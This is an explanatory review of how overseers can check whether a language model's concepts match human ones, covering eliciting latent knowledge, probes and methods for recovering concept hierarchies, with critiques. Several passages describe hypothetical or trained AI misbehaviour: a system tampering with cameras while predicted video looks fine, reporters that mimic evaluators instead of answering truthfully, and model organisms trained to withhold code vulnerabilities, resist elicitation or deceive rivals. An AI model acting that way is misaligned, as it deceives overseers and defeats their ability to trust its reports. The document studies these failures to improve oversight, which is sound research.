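# Using recovered concept hierarchies to check ontology match between models and human overseers

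## Ontology mismatch and why an overseer would check for it

Ontology mismatch is a problem in overseeing AI systems that arises when a model's concepts do not correspond to those of its human overseers, so that a human question or label has no clear counterpart inside the model. Suppose an overseer asks a model how many trees are in a garden, but the model sorts plants by descent, as a botanist would. It groups the apple tree with the strawberry, since both belong to the rose family, and places the palm closer to the grasses than to the apple. Such a model could hold detailed information about every plant in the garden and still have no representation of "tree". The overseer might try to solve this by training a small classifier on the model's internal state, with apple, cherry and plum trees as positive examples and lettuce and grass as negative ones. That classifier may well detect the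 rose family instead. It would then score perfectly on its training examples but count the strawberries as trees and leave out the palm.

The garden example is invented, but milder mismatches occur in real models. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, discuss vision models that recognise many things but organise them differently from people, who group a car with an airplane and a giraffe with a sea turtle. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), the research behind their post, attributes this difference to the models' representations missing some of the levels of abstraction in human knowledge, which range from fine distinctions to coarse ones.

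An ontology here is the set of concepts, and relations among them, that a person or model uses to divide up the world. One part of it is a concept hierarchy, which orders concepts from general to specific by "is a kind of" links. The more general concept in a link is the parent and the more specific one is the child, so mammal is a child of animal and the parent of dog. People have written down many such hierarchies. Nobody writes one down for a language model, but researchers can recover parts of one from the numbers the model computes, and an overseer can then compare those parts with a human hierarchy.

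### A reporter that must answer in human terms

AI safety researchers usually discuss the problem using a scenario from the Alignment Research Center. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators. At its core is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to humans. Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks fine. Yet the predictor could hardly have predicted that video correctly without some internal trace of the fake or the tampering. This trace is the latent knowledge that the overseer wants to elicit.

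To extract the predictor's information, the developers add a reporter, a second output attached to the predictor's internal computation that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The predictor may not represent the vault in the question's terms. It might have a variable for each point in space, recording what occupies that point, while a human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". A good reporter goes through the points, finds the diamond and sets the human variable accordingly. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, doesn't use the points. It takes the predicted video and the actions, and answers with what a person who saw them would conclude.

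The direct translator computes some function f(z), where z is the state of the predictor's internal variables. The human simulator computes some function h(v), where v is the video and actions that a human sees. Developers can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they are sure of, which are those a careful person can answer correctly from v. On all of these questions f(z) = h(v), so the two reporters get the same training loss and their answers don't show which one training has produced. They give different answers when v misleads, which is when the overseer most needs the right answer. If the human labellers sometimes make mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator does, because it reproduces the mistakes.

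Harder training questions do not solve this. The person who planned the tampering could label it, or AI assistants could teach the labellers new science, but in both cases a simulator of the better-informed labeller also fits the new data. Christiano and colleagues then consider letting humans adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. Ontology mismatch becomes a problem here because the best model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber".

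Mismatch also undermines the hope that training could favour the translator for being simpler. The translator's complexity grows with the distance between the two ontologies, while the simulator's depends only on how complex the human picture of the world is. With enough layers in between (rigid bodies, molecules, atoms, fields), the simulator becomes simpler than the translator. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the model's internal units do not resemble any abstractions a person would recognise. They could not say whether finding the correspondence made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

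*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves part of this argument. It gives the example of a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of them right. Predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's verdict are both optimal on that data, but they give different answers on code whose bugs the engineer would miss. The paper proves more generally that if the evaluator errs somewhere outside the training distribution, and the training method is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training, the method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. Such a method therefore can't guarantee avoiding this outcome, though the theorem doesn't estimate how often it occurs. The theorem also covers only methods that depend on behaviour alone, and the paper mentions interpretability, the study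 of a model's internals, as a possible source of other feedback. Finally, the paper assumes that human and agent share one set of variables, which sets ontology mismatch aside. Without that assumption, it is hard even to define an honest answer to a question about something missing from the agent's model of the world.

Researchers are still building models to test elicitation methods on. Finke (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained models to withhold the vulnerabilities they find in code when the overseer seems not to know the answer, and to resist attempts to elicit it. Earlier test models revealed what they were hiding much more easily.

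### Looking inside the model

If the overseer cannot tell the two reporters apart by their answers, the next step is to examine the model's activations. At each layer, a language model turns a piece of input into a long list of numbers, called the activation at that layer. A probe is a small classifier, like the tree detector in the garden, that learns from activations to tell whether some concept is present. Many probes are linear, which means they compare a weighted sum of the numbers with a threshold. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes an early and fairly hopeful test on models that answer untruthfully when the name Bob appears in the prompt and truthfully when the name is Alice. Probes trained only on Alice's easy questions still recovered much of the truth on Bob's hard ones.

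Probes can have the same ambiguity as reporters, though. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) had models play a game in which they should report a secret bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the correct answer in the game are the same, so a probe fitted only on ally trials could be measuring either. Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). On rival trials, at the last layer of a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to deceive rivals, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.006, so it had the truth almost exactly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. This second probe had about twice as many training examples. The bit was also in the prompt for the model to copy, so the result is weak evidence about knowledge that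 a model has had to infer. But the ambiguity comes from the labels alone, because those on ally trials fit both readings. Removing it requires data on which the two readings disagree, and an overseer who knows less than the model has little such data.

A hierarchy might provide another kind of evidence. If a probe has really found "tree", the concept should fall below the model's representation of "plant" and above its representation of "maple". If it has found "rose family" instead, "strawberry" would fall below it and "pine" outside it. The overseer can check for these relations without labeling the hard cases.

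### How much mismatch to expect

The idea that structure can identify a concept is old. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose goals refer to states in its old model of the world, O₀, but which now uses a new model, O₁. The agent needs a map φ that assigns each state in O₁ a probability distribution over the states in O₀. The paper requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states.

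Such a map need not exist in any clean form, because two agents can make identical predictions with quite different concepts inside. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one agent's concept is sure to translate. Let Λ be a hidden variable in its model, and X₁ and X₂ two parts of the world about which both agents make the same predictions. Λ has to meet two conditions:

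- Mediation: given Λ, the two parts carry no further information about each other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone fixes Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the uncertainty that remains.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of the gas. A variable that meets both is a function of any hidden variables the other agent uses, provided those also satisfy mediation. No weaker condition guarantees this, and small departures from the conditions cause only limited error in the translation. Such variables do not always exist, and the interesting ones are usually approximate. Wentworth and Lorell still think convergence is largely the default in practice, because today's networks contain a lot of structure that people can interpret.

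Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the opposite premise. They expect careful inspection to reveal differences even in concepts that seem shared, such as sentiment or code quality. They also argue that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap, not close it as some expect of larger models, because they will have concepts with no human counterpart. Banerji (2026) treats this case formally. An overseer can't infer much from either premise about whether a particular model shares a particular concept. Finding out requires measurement, which in turn requires a definition of a match.

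### Four senses of "match"

A model's concepts can match a person's in four ways: the model can have the same concepts, draw the same boundaries around them, arrange them in the same hierarchy, or use them for the same purposes. A model can match in one of these ways but not another.

Existence means that something inside the model stands for "tree". *Asking without Telling* (2020) looked for this in the early language models ELMo and BERT by inducing categories from their representations and comparing them with human categories. It found a category for people in ELMo and one for dates in BERT. The paper takes a match with a human category as strong evidence that the concept is present and salient in the model. Failure to find a category is weaker evidence that the concept is absent, because the result also depends on the probe's design and the data.

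A concept's boundary determines which things fall under it. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) clustered 1,049 items by their representations in more than 40 models and scored the clusters against human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical grouping. Every model scored above chance, and BERT-large, a small model by current standards, reached 0.60. The experimenters set the number of clusters to match the number of human categories, which helped the models somewhat. The same models did poorly at distinguishing typical members of a category from marginal ones, such as a robin from a penguin among birds. For most models, the correlation with human judgments of typicality was below 0.2.

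A hierarchy records how concepts are ordered. The usual standard of comparison for English is WordNet, a lexical database for use by computer programs. It groups words into sets of synonyms, each standing for one concept, and links the sets by several relations, including "is a kind of" (Miller 1995, *WordNet*). That relation is transitive. A sugar maple is a maple, a maple is a tree and a tree is a plant, so a sugar maple is a plant. Because a noun concept usually has only one parent, the links arrange the nouns into a hierarchy. A word with several senses appears in several places, as "leaf" does for the part of a plant, the sheet of paper and the flap of a table. WordNet had more than 90,000 word senses in 1995.

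A reference taxonomy is the human-made hierarchy used as the standard of comparison, and the choice of taxonomy affects the result. WordNet includes the category "tree", but a botanist's classification by descent does not, so the model in the garden example would match WordNet badly and the botanist's classification well.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for WordNet's hierarchy inside the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3, using more than 900 WordNet concepts. They studied the models' unembedding vectors. A model's last layer has one of these vectors for each word piece in its vocabulary, and the model uses that vector and the final activation to compute the probability of producing that piece next. *Abstraction Alignment* (2024) also compares models with a human hierarchy, but it uses a model's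 decisions as a proxy for its internals.

It is harder to show that a model uses a concept. A model might have "tree" in the right place under "plant" but not use it when answering the overseer's question. Researchers can test this by changing the activations during a run, for instance by removing whatever represents "tree", and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

The geometry of the vectors cannot replace that test. Words close together in WordNet also occur together more often in text, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, this is enough to make word vectors separate first into broad branches and then into finer ones. The paper reports this pattern in word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. A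 hierarchy in the vectors therefore need not reflect any mechanism in the model that works with hierarchies. Some researchers think the geometry is too uninformative to be useful for oversight at all.

A recovered hierarchy directly tests whether the model orders concepts the way its overseer does. It also gives some evidence that the model has those concepts, since a concept needs a vector before anyone can place it in the hierarchy. But a procedure that fits a vector to any list of words will return one even for a concept the model lacks. Comparing the boundaries of concepts requires checking which items fall under each one, and testing how the model uses them requires interventions.

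### What an overseer could do with a hierarchy

The most direct application is to detect mismatch by comparing the recovered hierarchy with a reference taxonomy and looking for concepts with the wrong parent or none. In the garden example, apple would appear next to strawberry with no "tree" above it, a sign that the model may answer questions about trees incorrectly. The comparison requires no labels on hard cases, but the overseer must have chosen a taxonomy that reflects the relevant distinctions.

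A hierarchy could also make probes more reliable. If "tree" is a child of "plant", a tree probe should not fire where a plant probe does not. The hierarchy suggests which negative examples to collect. Shrubs and strawberries, which are near neighbours of trees, would have revealed that the classifier was faulty, while lettuce and grass did not.

The remaining proposal is a reusable library of concepts for auditors. Many of its entries would come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn without labels to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature may not correspond to a human concept, and the dictionary is unordered. If the features were arranged in a hierarchy, an auditor could start from a general entry and work down to specific ones, then check the same categories in the next model, to the extent that it has them.

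## Recovering a hierarchy from a taxonomy that people supply

An overseer can study how a model orders its concepts by starting from a taxonomy that people have already written. The taxonomy supplies the concepts, the names under each one and the links between them. The overseer still has to find a vector for each concept inside the model and check whether the relations between the vectors match the links. Park and colleagues tried this with the unembedding vectors in the last layer, and *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) tried it with activations in the middle layers.

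### A concept vector from a list of words

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a set of word pieces. The set for "mammal" contains the pieces in the vocabulary that name mammals, such as "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". One concept falls under another if its set lies inside the other's, which is how they represent each "is a kind of" link in WordNet. They used 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. Some WordNet concepts have several parents, so they picked one parent for each to make the hierarchy a tree. They also merged any parent that had only one child with that child.

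Next they whiten the unembedding vectors, which settles what counts as a right angle. After a text x, the model gives word piece y a probability proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is the unembedding vector. Only these dot products affect the output. Anyone could stretch or skew all the unembedding vectors, apply the opposite distortion to the activations, and get the same probabilities from a space with different angles. The raw angles are therefore somewhat arbitrary. Park and colleagues use the version

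g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]),

where E[γ] is the average unembedding vector and Cov(γ) is the matrix that records how the coordinates vary together. An earlier paper by three of them gives the reason for this choice. In the whitened space, concepts that can vary independently should lie at right angles, as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to should.

They then estimate a vector v(w) for each concept w. Let m be the mean of the whitened vectors of the words under w, and C their covariance matrix. The estimate is

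d = C†m / |C†m|,  v(w) = (d · m) d,

where C† is the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse of a matrix that may not have one. This is a variant of linear discriminant analysis, an old statistical method for telling classes apart. The direction d favours coordinates on which the concept's words agree, and the length d · m is how far along d the average word lies. The mean m could serve as a concept vector by itself, but individual words scatter more widely around it.

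### Why the theory predicts right angles

A vector for "animal" ought to make animal words more likely when added to the final activation, without changing the odds between "dog" and "cat". A vector that changed those odds would mix "animal" with something more specific.

Adding a vector u to the (suitably transformed) activation changes the log-odds of word y₁ over word y₀ by u · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)). If y₁ and y₀ are both animals, this change must be zero, so u · g(y) must be the same for every animal word y. By the same reasoning, it must be the same for every non-animal word. Park and colleagues place the origin of the space so that the value for non-animal words is 0. If u has length 1, the value for animal words is then a single positive number b. They make b the length of the concept vector, so v(animal) = b u. Then v(animal) · g(y) equals |v(animal)|² for every animal word and 0 for every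 other word.

With lengths fixed, it makes sense to subtract one concept vector from another. The difference v(mammal) − v(animal) has a dot product of zero with any word outside "animal". Inside "animal", it separates the mammals from the rest. It is therefore the direction of a choice that arises only among animals, and adding v(animal) should leave that choice alone. In the whitened space this means that the two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles:

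v(animal) · (v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0.

Each step down the hierarchy then adds a component at right angles to the parent's vector. The vector for "dog" is the vector for "animal", plus a step to "mammal", plus a step to "dog". By Pythagoras, a child's vector is longer than its parent's. Siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" should also point in fairly similar directions, since both their vectors include the full vector for "animal".

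The same reasoning covers a choice among several values, such as mammal, bird and fish. Park and colleagues represent this choice by a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one concept vector at each corner, here a triangle. They prove that k mutually exclusive values form a simplex, the general version of a triangle, if the model can give those values any combination of probabilities. If the three vectors lay on one line instead, moving along that line could not raise the probability of "fish" without also changing the odds between "mammal" and "bird". The definition also allows a polytope for the set dog, sandwich and running, so having a polytope does not show that a category is natural.

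### What the tests found in Gemma and LLaMA-3

All of this depends on the vectors existing, so Park and colleagues tested whether they do. They fitted each vector to 70% of a concept's words and computed v(w) · g(y) / |v(w)|² for the other 30%. Under the theory, this value should be 1 for words under the concept and 0 for random words. In Gemma 2B, the averages were close to these values. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the values for the held-out words also fell to about 0. An overseer could use this test to detect a concept that the model lacks. For example, if a model sorted plants by descent, held-out trees from other plant families should score poorly on the vector for "tree".

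The cosine between v(parent) and v(child) − v(parent) was also close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, as predicted. (A cosine of 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.) This result is weak evidence by itself, because even random vectors are nearly orthogonal in 2,048 dimensions. Park and colleagues therefore ran two controls. Replacing the true parent with a random concept moved the cosine far from 0. Shuffling the unembedding vectors did not, at least while every child's words also appeared in its parent's list, because that overlap alone produces a right angle. When they broke the overlap by drawing a separate 70% sample of words for each concept, the shuffled cosines moved to around −0.2, while the real ones stayed near 0. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* still takes up the dispute over whether the orthogonality is trivial. Nava and Wyart accept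 that the hierarchical geometry is real, but they argue that it need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

The result depends on the whitening. The right angles disappeared when Park and colleagues only centred the vectors. With whitening, they found the same patterns for Gemma's verbs and LLaMA-3-8B's nouns, though in both cases a minority of the concepts had no vector.

They also added the vector that leads from "plant" to "animal", scaled to length 1, which raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average but changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. A vector from "scientist" to "contestant" changed the log-odds for its own contrast by 14.42 and for the contrast between athletes and players by −0.15. The changes varied around these averages, with a standard deviation above 1 for the child pairs. The edit comes after the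 last layer, where its effect on the log-odds is a fixed dot product that does not depend on the text. The model does no further processing that the edit could disturb, so the test shows little about whether the model uses the hierarchy to work out an answer.

The choice of taxonomy caused some difficulty because WordNet divides animals into groups such as "chordate", "aquatic vertebrate" and "invertebrate", which few people would think of first. Park and colleagues illustrated the geometry with mammals, birds and fish, using word lists that ChatGPT-4 generated and they checked by hand. In these plots, Gemma's vectors for the words gather near the corners of the predicted triangle, and the triangle is perpendicular to the vector for "animal". The plots therefore show agreement with everyday categories, but the tests on hundreds of concepts measured agreement with WordNet's categories.

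### A map for each level of the hierarchy

Sakata and colleagues wanted to study earlier layers and names that span several word pieces, such as "Babe Ruth". They built on a method from *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023), which uses a linear map to approximate how a model gets from a subject ("Paris") to an object ("France") in a sentence. Chanin and colleagues worried that an ordinary probe may detect a property that accompanies a concept but doesn't influence the output. On Llama2-7b, the directions from their method classified 81% of subjects correctly, against 73% for a standard linear classifier. The directions also changed the model's answer as intended in 78% of cases, against 69% for the classifier.

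Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE), the version of Sakata and colleagues, fits a separate map for each depth in each domain. For the link from Osaka to Japan, it works as follows:

1. Record the activation s at the last word piece of "Osaka" in one layer, and the average activation o over the word pieces of "Japan" in a later one. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, these are layers 12 and 21.
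2. Approximate the computation between them as o ≈ Ws + b. The matrix W is an average Jacobian, a table of how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. Eight examples are enough to estimate it.
3. Run the map backwards. A low-rank pseudo-inverse W† turns the parent's activation into W†(o − b), a vector in the space of the children. Averaging these over the examples with the same parent and scaling the result to length 1 gives a concept vector v(Japan).
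4. Assign a new child, with activation a, to the parent c whose v(c) · a is largest.

The backward map can be applied to parents that were absent from the training examples, which allows a demanding test. Sakata and colleagues split each tree near the root. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa.

The five domains were locations, research topics, persons, organisations and organisms. Their hierarchies do not all use the same relation. Osaka is part of Japan, for example, while Babe Ruth is an individual baseball player. The organisms, which Sakata and colleagues took from Park and colleagues and rearranged into Linnaean groups, come closest to the "is a kind of" links in WordNet.

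Sakata and colleagues compared LHE with two baselines. One was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier. Since an SVM cannot predict a parent it has never seen, they gave it some of the test data to train on. The other, input averaging, uses the mean activation of a parent's known children as its concept vector. For the interventions, they subtracted the vector of a child's parent from its activation at every layer and added the vector of a different parent. They counted a success if the new parent became more probable than the old one. With Llama 3.1 8B, the shares of correct placements and successful interventions were:

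| Domain | Placement: LHE | SVM | Averaging | Intervention: LHE | SVM | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Persons | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

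LHE outperforms both baselines in every row, despite the SVM's advantage. Individual interventions could still fail. One edit made the model identify the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player, but another did not stop it from calling LeBron James a basketball player.

The other three models were Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. On items that all four models shared, placement accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.98 and intervention success from 0.12 to 0.75. The largest model, Qwen3 14B, was often the hardest to steer. On locations and organisms, interventions on it succeeded slightly less often with LHE than with input averaging. Sakata and colleagues suggest that whatever drives this model's predictions may not be linear, but their results with a different prompt make that less convincing. When they replaced the multiple-choice format with plain sentences of the form "X is a Y", intervention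 success with Qwen3 14B rose from 0.28 to 0.78 for persons and from 0.12 to 0.47 for organisms. An overseer who tried only one prompt could badly misjudge how much a concept vector affects the model.

Sakata and colleagues also varied the rank of W†, which limits how many dimensions the backward map can use. Scores peaked at roughly 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have between 3,072 and 5,120. These small subspaces differ between domains. A map fitted on one domain often placed items from another quite well, but interventions with it worked much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. *言語モデルに線形に内在する階層的概念*, an earlier Japanese paper by the same team, reports a similar weakening when a map was used at a different depth from the one it was fitted on. Accurate placement is therefore poor evidence that the model relies on the same vector when it predicts a word.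 An auditor who needs working interventions would have to fit new maps for each domain and level.

Across domains, the arrangements of the concept vectors are more similar than the subspaces are. Sakata and colleagues treated each domain's vectors as a cloud of points and compared the shapes of the clouds. The average distance between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. Some of that gap may arise because the nouns were represented by raw activations, while the hierarchical domains were represented by vectors that had gone through the backward map.

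### What each method needs and can reach

The method of Park and colleagues takes little compute because it needs no prompts or runs of the model, only the unembedding vectors and a good number of words for each concept. But it can only handle names that are a single word piece, so it could place "maple" but not "sugar maple". Each piece also has the same unembedding vector in every context, so "leaf" has the same vector on a tree as in a book. Park and colleagues regard the geometry of the inner layers as an open problem, because their whitening step applies only to the last layer.

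LHE can handle names of any length, and its activations depend on the prompt. Its interventions are also more informative, since the model keeps computing after the edit and the edit can affect that later computation. But LHE needs worked examples for every level of every domain, and someone has to choose the layers and the rank. Sakata and colleagues chose the settings with the best average of placement and intervention scores, which may make the results look slightly better than they are.

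Both methods take their candidate concepts from people. If a model groups whales, sharks and squid under a concept of "sea creature", neither method will find it unless it is on the list. The problem is worse for LHE, because it always assigns a child to one of the listed parents, however poor the fit. With Park and colleagues' method, a poor fit can show up in the held-out words or the angles. Methods based on sparse autoencoders do not start from a human list.

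### The items that the filter removes

Before fitting any maps, Sakata and colleagues asked each model multiple-choice questions about the links in the taxonomy and kept only the links for which the model picked the right parent. Chanin and colleagues filtered facts the same way because they assumed that a model that answers wrongly lacks the knowledge, so the example would only add noise.

This filter is reasonable for studying how a model stores what it knows. For an overseer looking for ontology mismatch, it creates a selection effect, because a model that divides a domain differently will often give answers that are wrong according to the taxonomy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the filter kept 25,037 of 27,971 lowest-level locations, but only 1,959 of 4,464 lowest-level research topics and 48 of 87 second-level groups of organisms. The model must simply not have known some of the removed items, and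 the counts do not show how many. Still, an overseer would want to start with the removed items, which the accuracy figures for LHE exclude.

Mismatches can also remain after filtering, since a model may behave like the human simulator and give the label people use while grouping the item differently internally.

One way to avoid the filter is to fit the vectors to the model's own answers, right or wrong. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) did this for four properties of sentences: language, tense, subjectivity and truthfulness. The probe receives the model's activation for a sentence without the question, and learns to predict the probability the model gives each answer when it sees the sentence and question together. On subjectivity, Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly below a baseline that always gives the most common answer, but the probe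 still reproduced the model's answers well, with an F1 score of 0.88 (1 is perfect). Applied to a hierarchy, such a probe could show where the model would put each item, and the overseer could compare that with the taxonomy.

Valer and colleagues did not test hierarchies, and their approach has weaknesses. If a model gives nearly the same answer to everything, as Gemma-2-2B did on subjectivity, a probe can match its answers without finding anything. A probe fitted to answers may also learn only what the model would say to a person. Valer and colleagues also tried a Jacobian-based method like the one LHE uses, and it missed several linear relations that their own probe detected. The two methods used different prompts, so the comparison isn't clean. Even so, a low LHE score is weak evidence that a model lacks a hierarchy.

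### The dolphin that became a fish

In the taxonomy, a dolphin is a cetacean (the group of whales and dolphins) and a cetacean is a mammal. In one of Sakata and colleagues' examples from Llama 3.1 8B, LHE correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans but chose "fish" at the next level. Since the maps connect neighbouring levels, it probably based the second choice on the activation for "Cetacea", not the one for "dolphin". Although the result looks like the sort of discovery an overseer hopes for, the model had presumably picked "mammal" when asked, because the filter should have kept only links that the model answers correctly.

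Several things could explain the result:

- The model may group whales with fish internally, perhaps because both live in the sea and have fins, and give the human label only when asked. This would be a real mismatch.
- The map may have picked up a property that goes along with being a fish, such as living in water, while the model's concept of a fish is quite ordinary. Texts about whales share many words with texts about fish, and Nava and Wyart's work shows how strongly shared contexts shape word vectors.
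- The map may simply be inaccurate. Sakata and colleagues estimated it from eight examples, taken from other branches of the tree.
- The activation may come too early. LHE reads the child at layer 12 of 32, and the model may only settle on "mammal" later.
- The word may be ambiguous. "Dolphin" is also a name for a food fish, the mahi-mahi, though this matters only if the second step did use the activation for "dolphin".

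The least interesting explanation is that the map is inaccurate, and this is probably the one to assume at first. LHE misplaced more than a quarter of the organisms in this model, so we should expect a few striking errors. The taxonomy can also be wrong. In another example, LHE put computer science under the social sciences, which counted as an error because the taxonomy lists it as a physical science.

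More cases would help distinguish the explanations. If the model or the map groups animals by where they live, seals and manatees should also end up among the fish. If the map is just noisy, misplaced mammals should also be scattered among the birds and reptiles, and refitting the map on eight different examples should move the cetaceans somewhere else.

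## Testing whether the recovered hierarchy is real

Looking for seals among the fish can show whether one odd placement is noise, but the geometry that Park and colleagues found might still appear for any lists of words. If it does, the right angle between "animal" and the step from "animal" to "mammal" is a general property of high-dimensional vectors, and an overseer can learn nothing about the model from it.

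Golechha, Bushnaq, Ong, Kayal and Schoots make this objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They ran Park and colleagues' code, with the same settings, on cases where it should have found no hierarchy.

### Emotions, nonsense and an untrained model

Two of the cases were sets of word lists written by ChatGPT. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, the shorter post that grew into the critique, gives samples of both. One set sorts emotion words into groups such as joy ("mirth", "bliss") and sadness ("anguish", "melancholy"). The other has five nonsense groups of roughly a hundred unrelated words each. One group begins with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".

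The critics plotted words on the plane containing the vectors for sadness and for emotions in general. The joy words gathered around zero on the sadness axis, although the critics expected negative values because joy and sadness are opposites. They also worried about steering, because if opposites are perpendicular, pushing the model away from sadness would not push it towards joy. The nonsense groups gave much the same plot, and their vectors formed a polytope, as the vectors for mammals, birds and fish had.

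In the third case, Golechha and colleagues replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones, as in a model before training. The animal categories still produced right angles and polytopes. Since an untrained model has learned nothing about animals, neither pattern alone can show that a model has learned anything about them.

The polytope part of the objection is hard to dispute, because any three points that are not on a line form a triangle, and random points in 2,048 dimensions practically never line up. In a reply to the shorter post, Kiho Park, the first author of the original paper, did not defend the polytopes as a discovery. Park described the contribution as a definition of concept vectors that have lengths as well as directions, from which the polytopes follow. The testable claim is that the words of each category gather at the corners, though Park noted that in practice they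 scatter slightly.

### Why right angles are easy to get

Golechha and colleagues attribute the right angles to two causes, high dimension and whitening. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0 and typically differs from 0 by about 1/√n. For Gemma 2B, n is 2,048 and 1/√n is 0.022, so the angle between two random directions is usually within a degree or two of a right angle.

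Whitening pushes real word vectors towards being perpendicular to each other. It could make them all exactly perpendicular only if the vocabulary had no more words than the space has dimensions, and Gemma has about 125 word pieces for each dimension. Whitening still spreads the vectors equally in all n directions. If they all have the same length, this fixes the average squared cosine over all pairs at 1/n (counting each vector's pair with itself), so the typical cosine is 1/√n. Training can change which pairs are exceptions, such as "dog" and "cat", but not the average, so a useful test has to look at particular pairs.

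*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder found no meaningful features in unembedding vectors without whitening. An overseer may therefore still have good reason to whiten, but then needs controls that are whitened in the same way.

### Six made-up words

The critics illustrate the problem with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. After whitening, each token's vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to the other five. The critics then invent a hierarchy in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". This hierarchy is unrelated to how anyone uses the tokens, yet the critics state that all of Park and colleagues' relations hold for it.

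They represent each concept by the sum of its tokens' vectors, so v(blegg) = a + b + c, v(lant) = a and v(nant) = b. The relation between a parent and a pair of siblings holds:

v(blegg) · (v(lant) − v(nant)) = 1 − 1 = 0.

The relation between a parent and its own child does not:

v(blegg) · (v(lant) − v(blegg)) = 1 − 3 = −2.

The critique gives this second value as 0, which is a mistake. As a cosine it is −0.82, far from a right angle. The mistake is easy to repair, though, because Park and colleagues' estimator behaves like an average and not like a sum. With v(blegg) = (a + b + c)/3, we get

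v(blegg) · (v(lant) − v(blegg)) = 1/3 − 3/9 = 0.

For any made-up hierarchy of perpendicular tokens, v(child) − v(parent) is perpendicular to v(parent). If the parent has N words and the child has some of them, then v(child) · v(parent) and |v(parent)|² both equal 1/N, so their difference is zero. This calculation uses only one fact about the hierarchy, that the child's words are also on the parent's list. Park and colleagues derive the same result for random vectors in an appendix.

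High dimension alone would not make a parent vector perpendicular to the step from parent to child, v(child) − v(parent). Two unrelated concept vectors are nearly perpendicular, but the step subtracts the whole parent vector. If the two vectors have equal length, the cosine between the parent and the step is about −0.71. The right angle therefore requires the parent and child to share words, as well as word vectors that are nearly perpendicular.

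We can check this by taking the shared word away. Estimate "lant" from a as before, but "blegg" only from b and c, so that v(blegg) = (b + c)/2. Then

v(blegg) · (v(lant) − v(blegg)) = 0 − 1/2 = −1/2,

and the cosine is −0.58. If the bleggs really had something in common in a trained model, a would point partly towards b and c. The first term would then be above 0 and could cancel the second. Estimating parent and child from different words therefore gives meaning a chance to affect the result.

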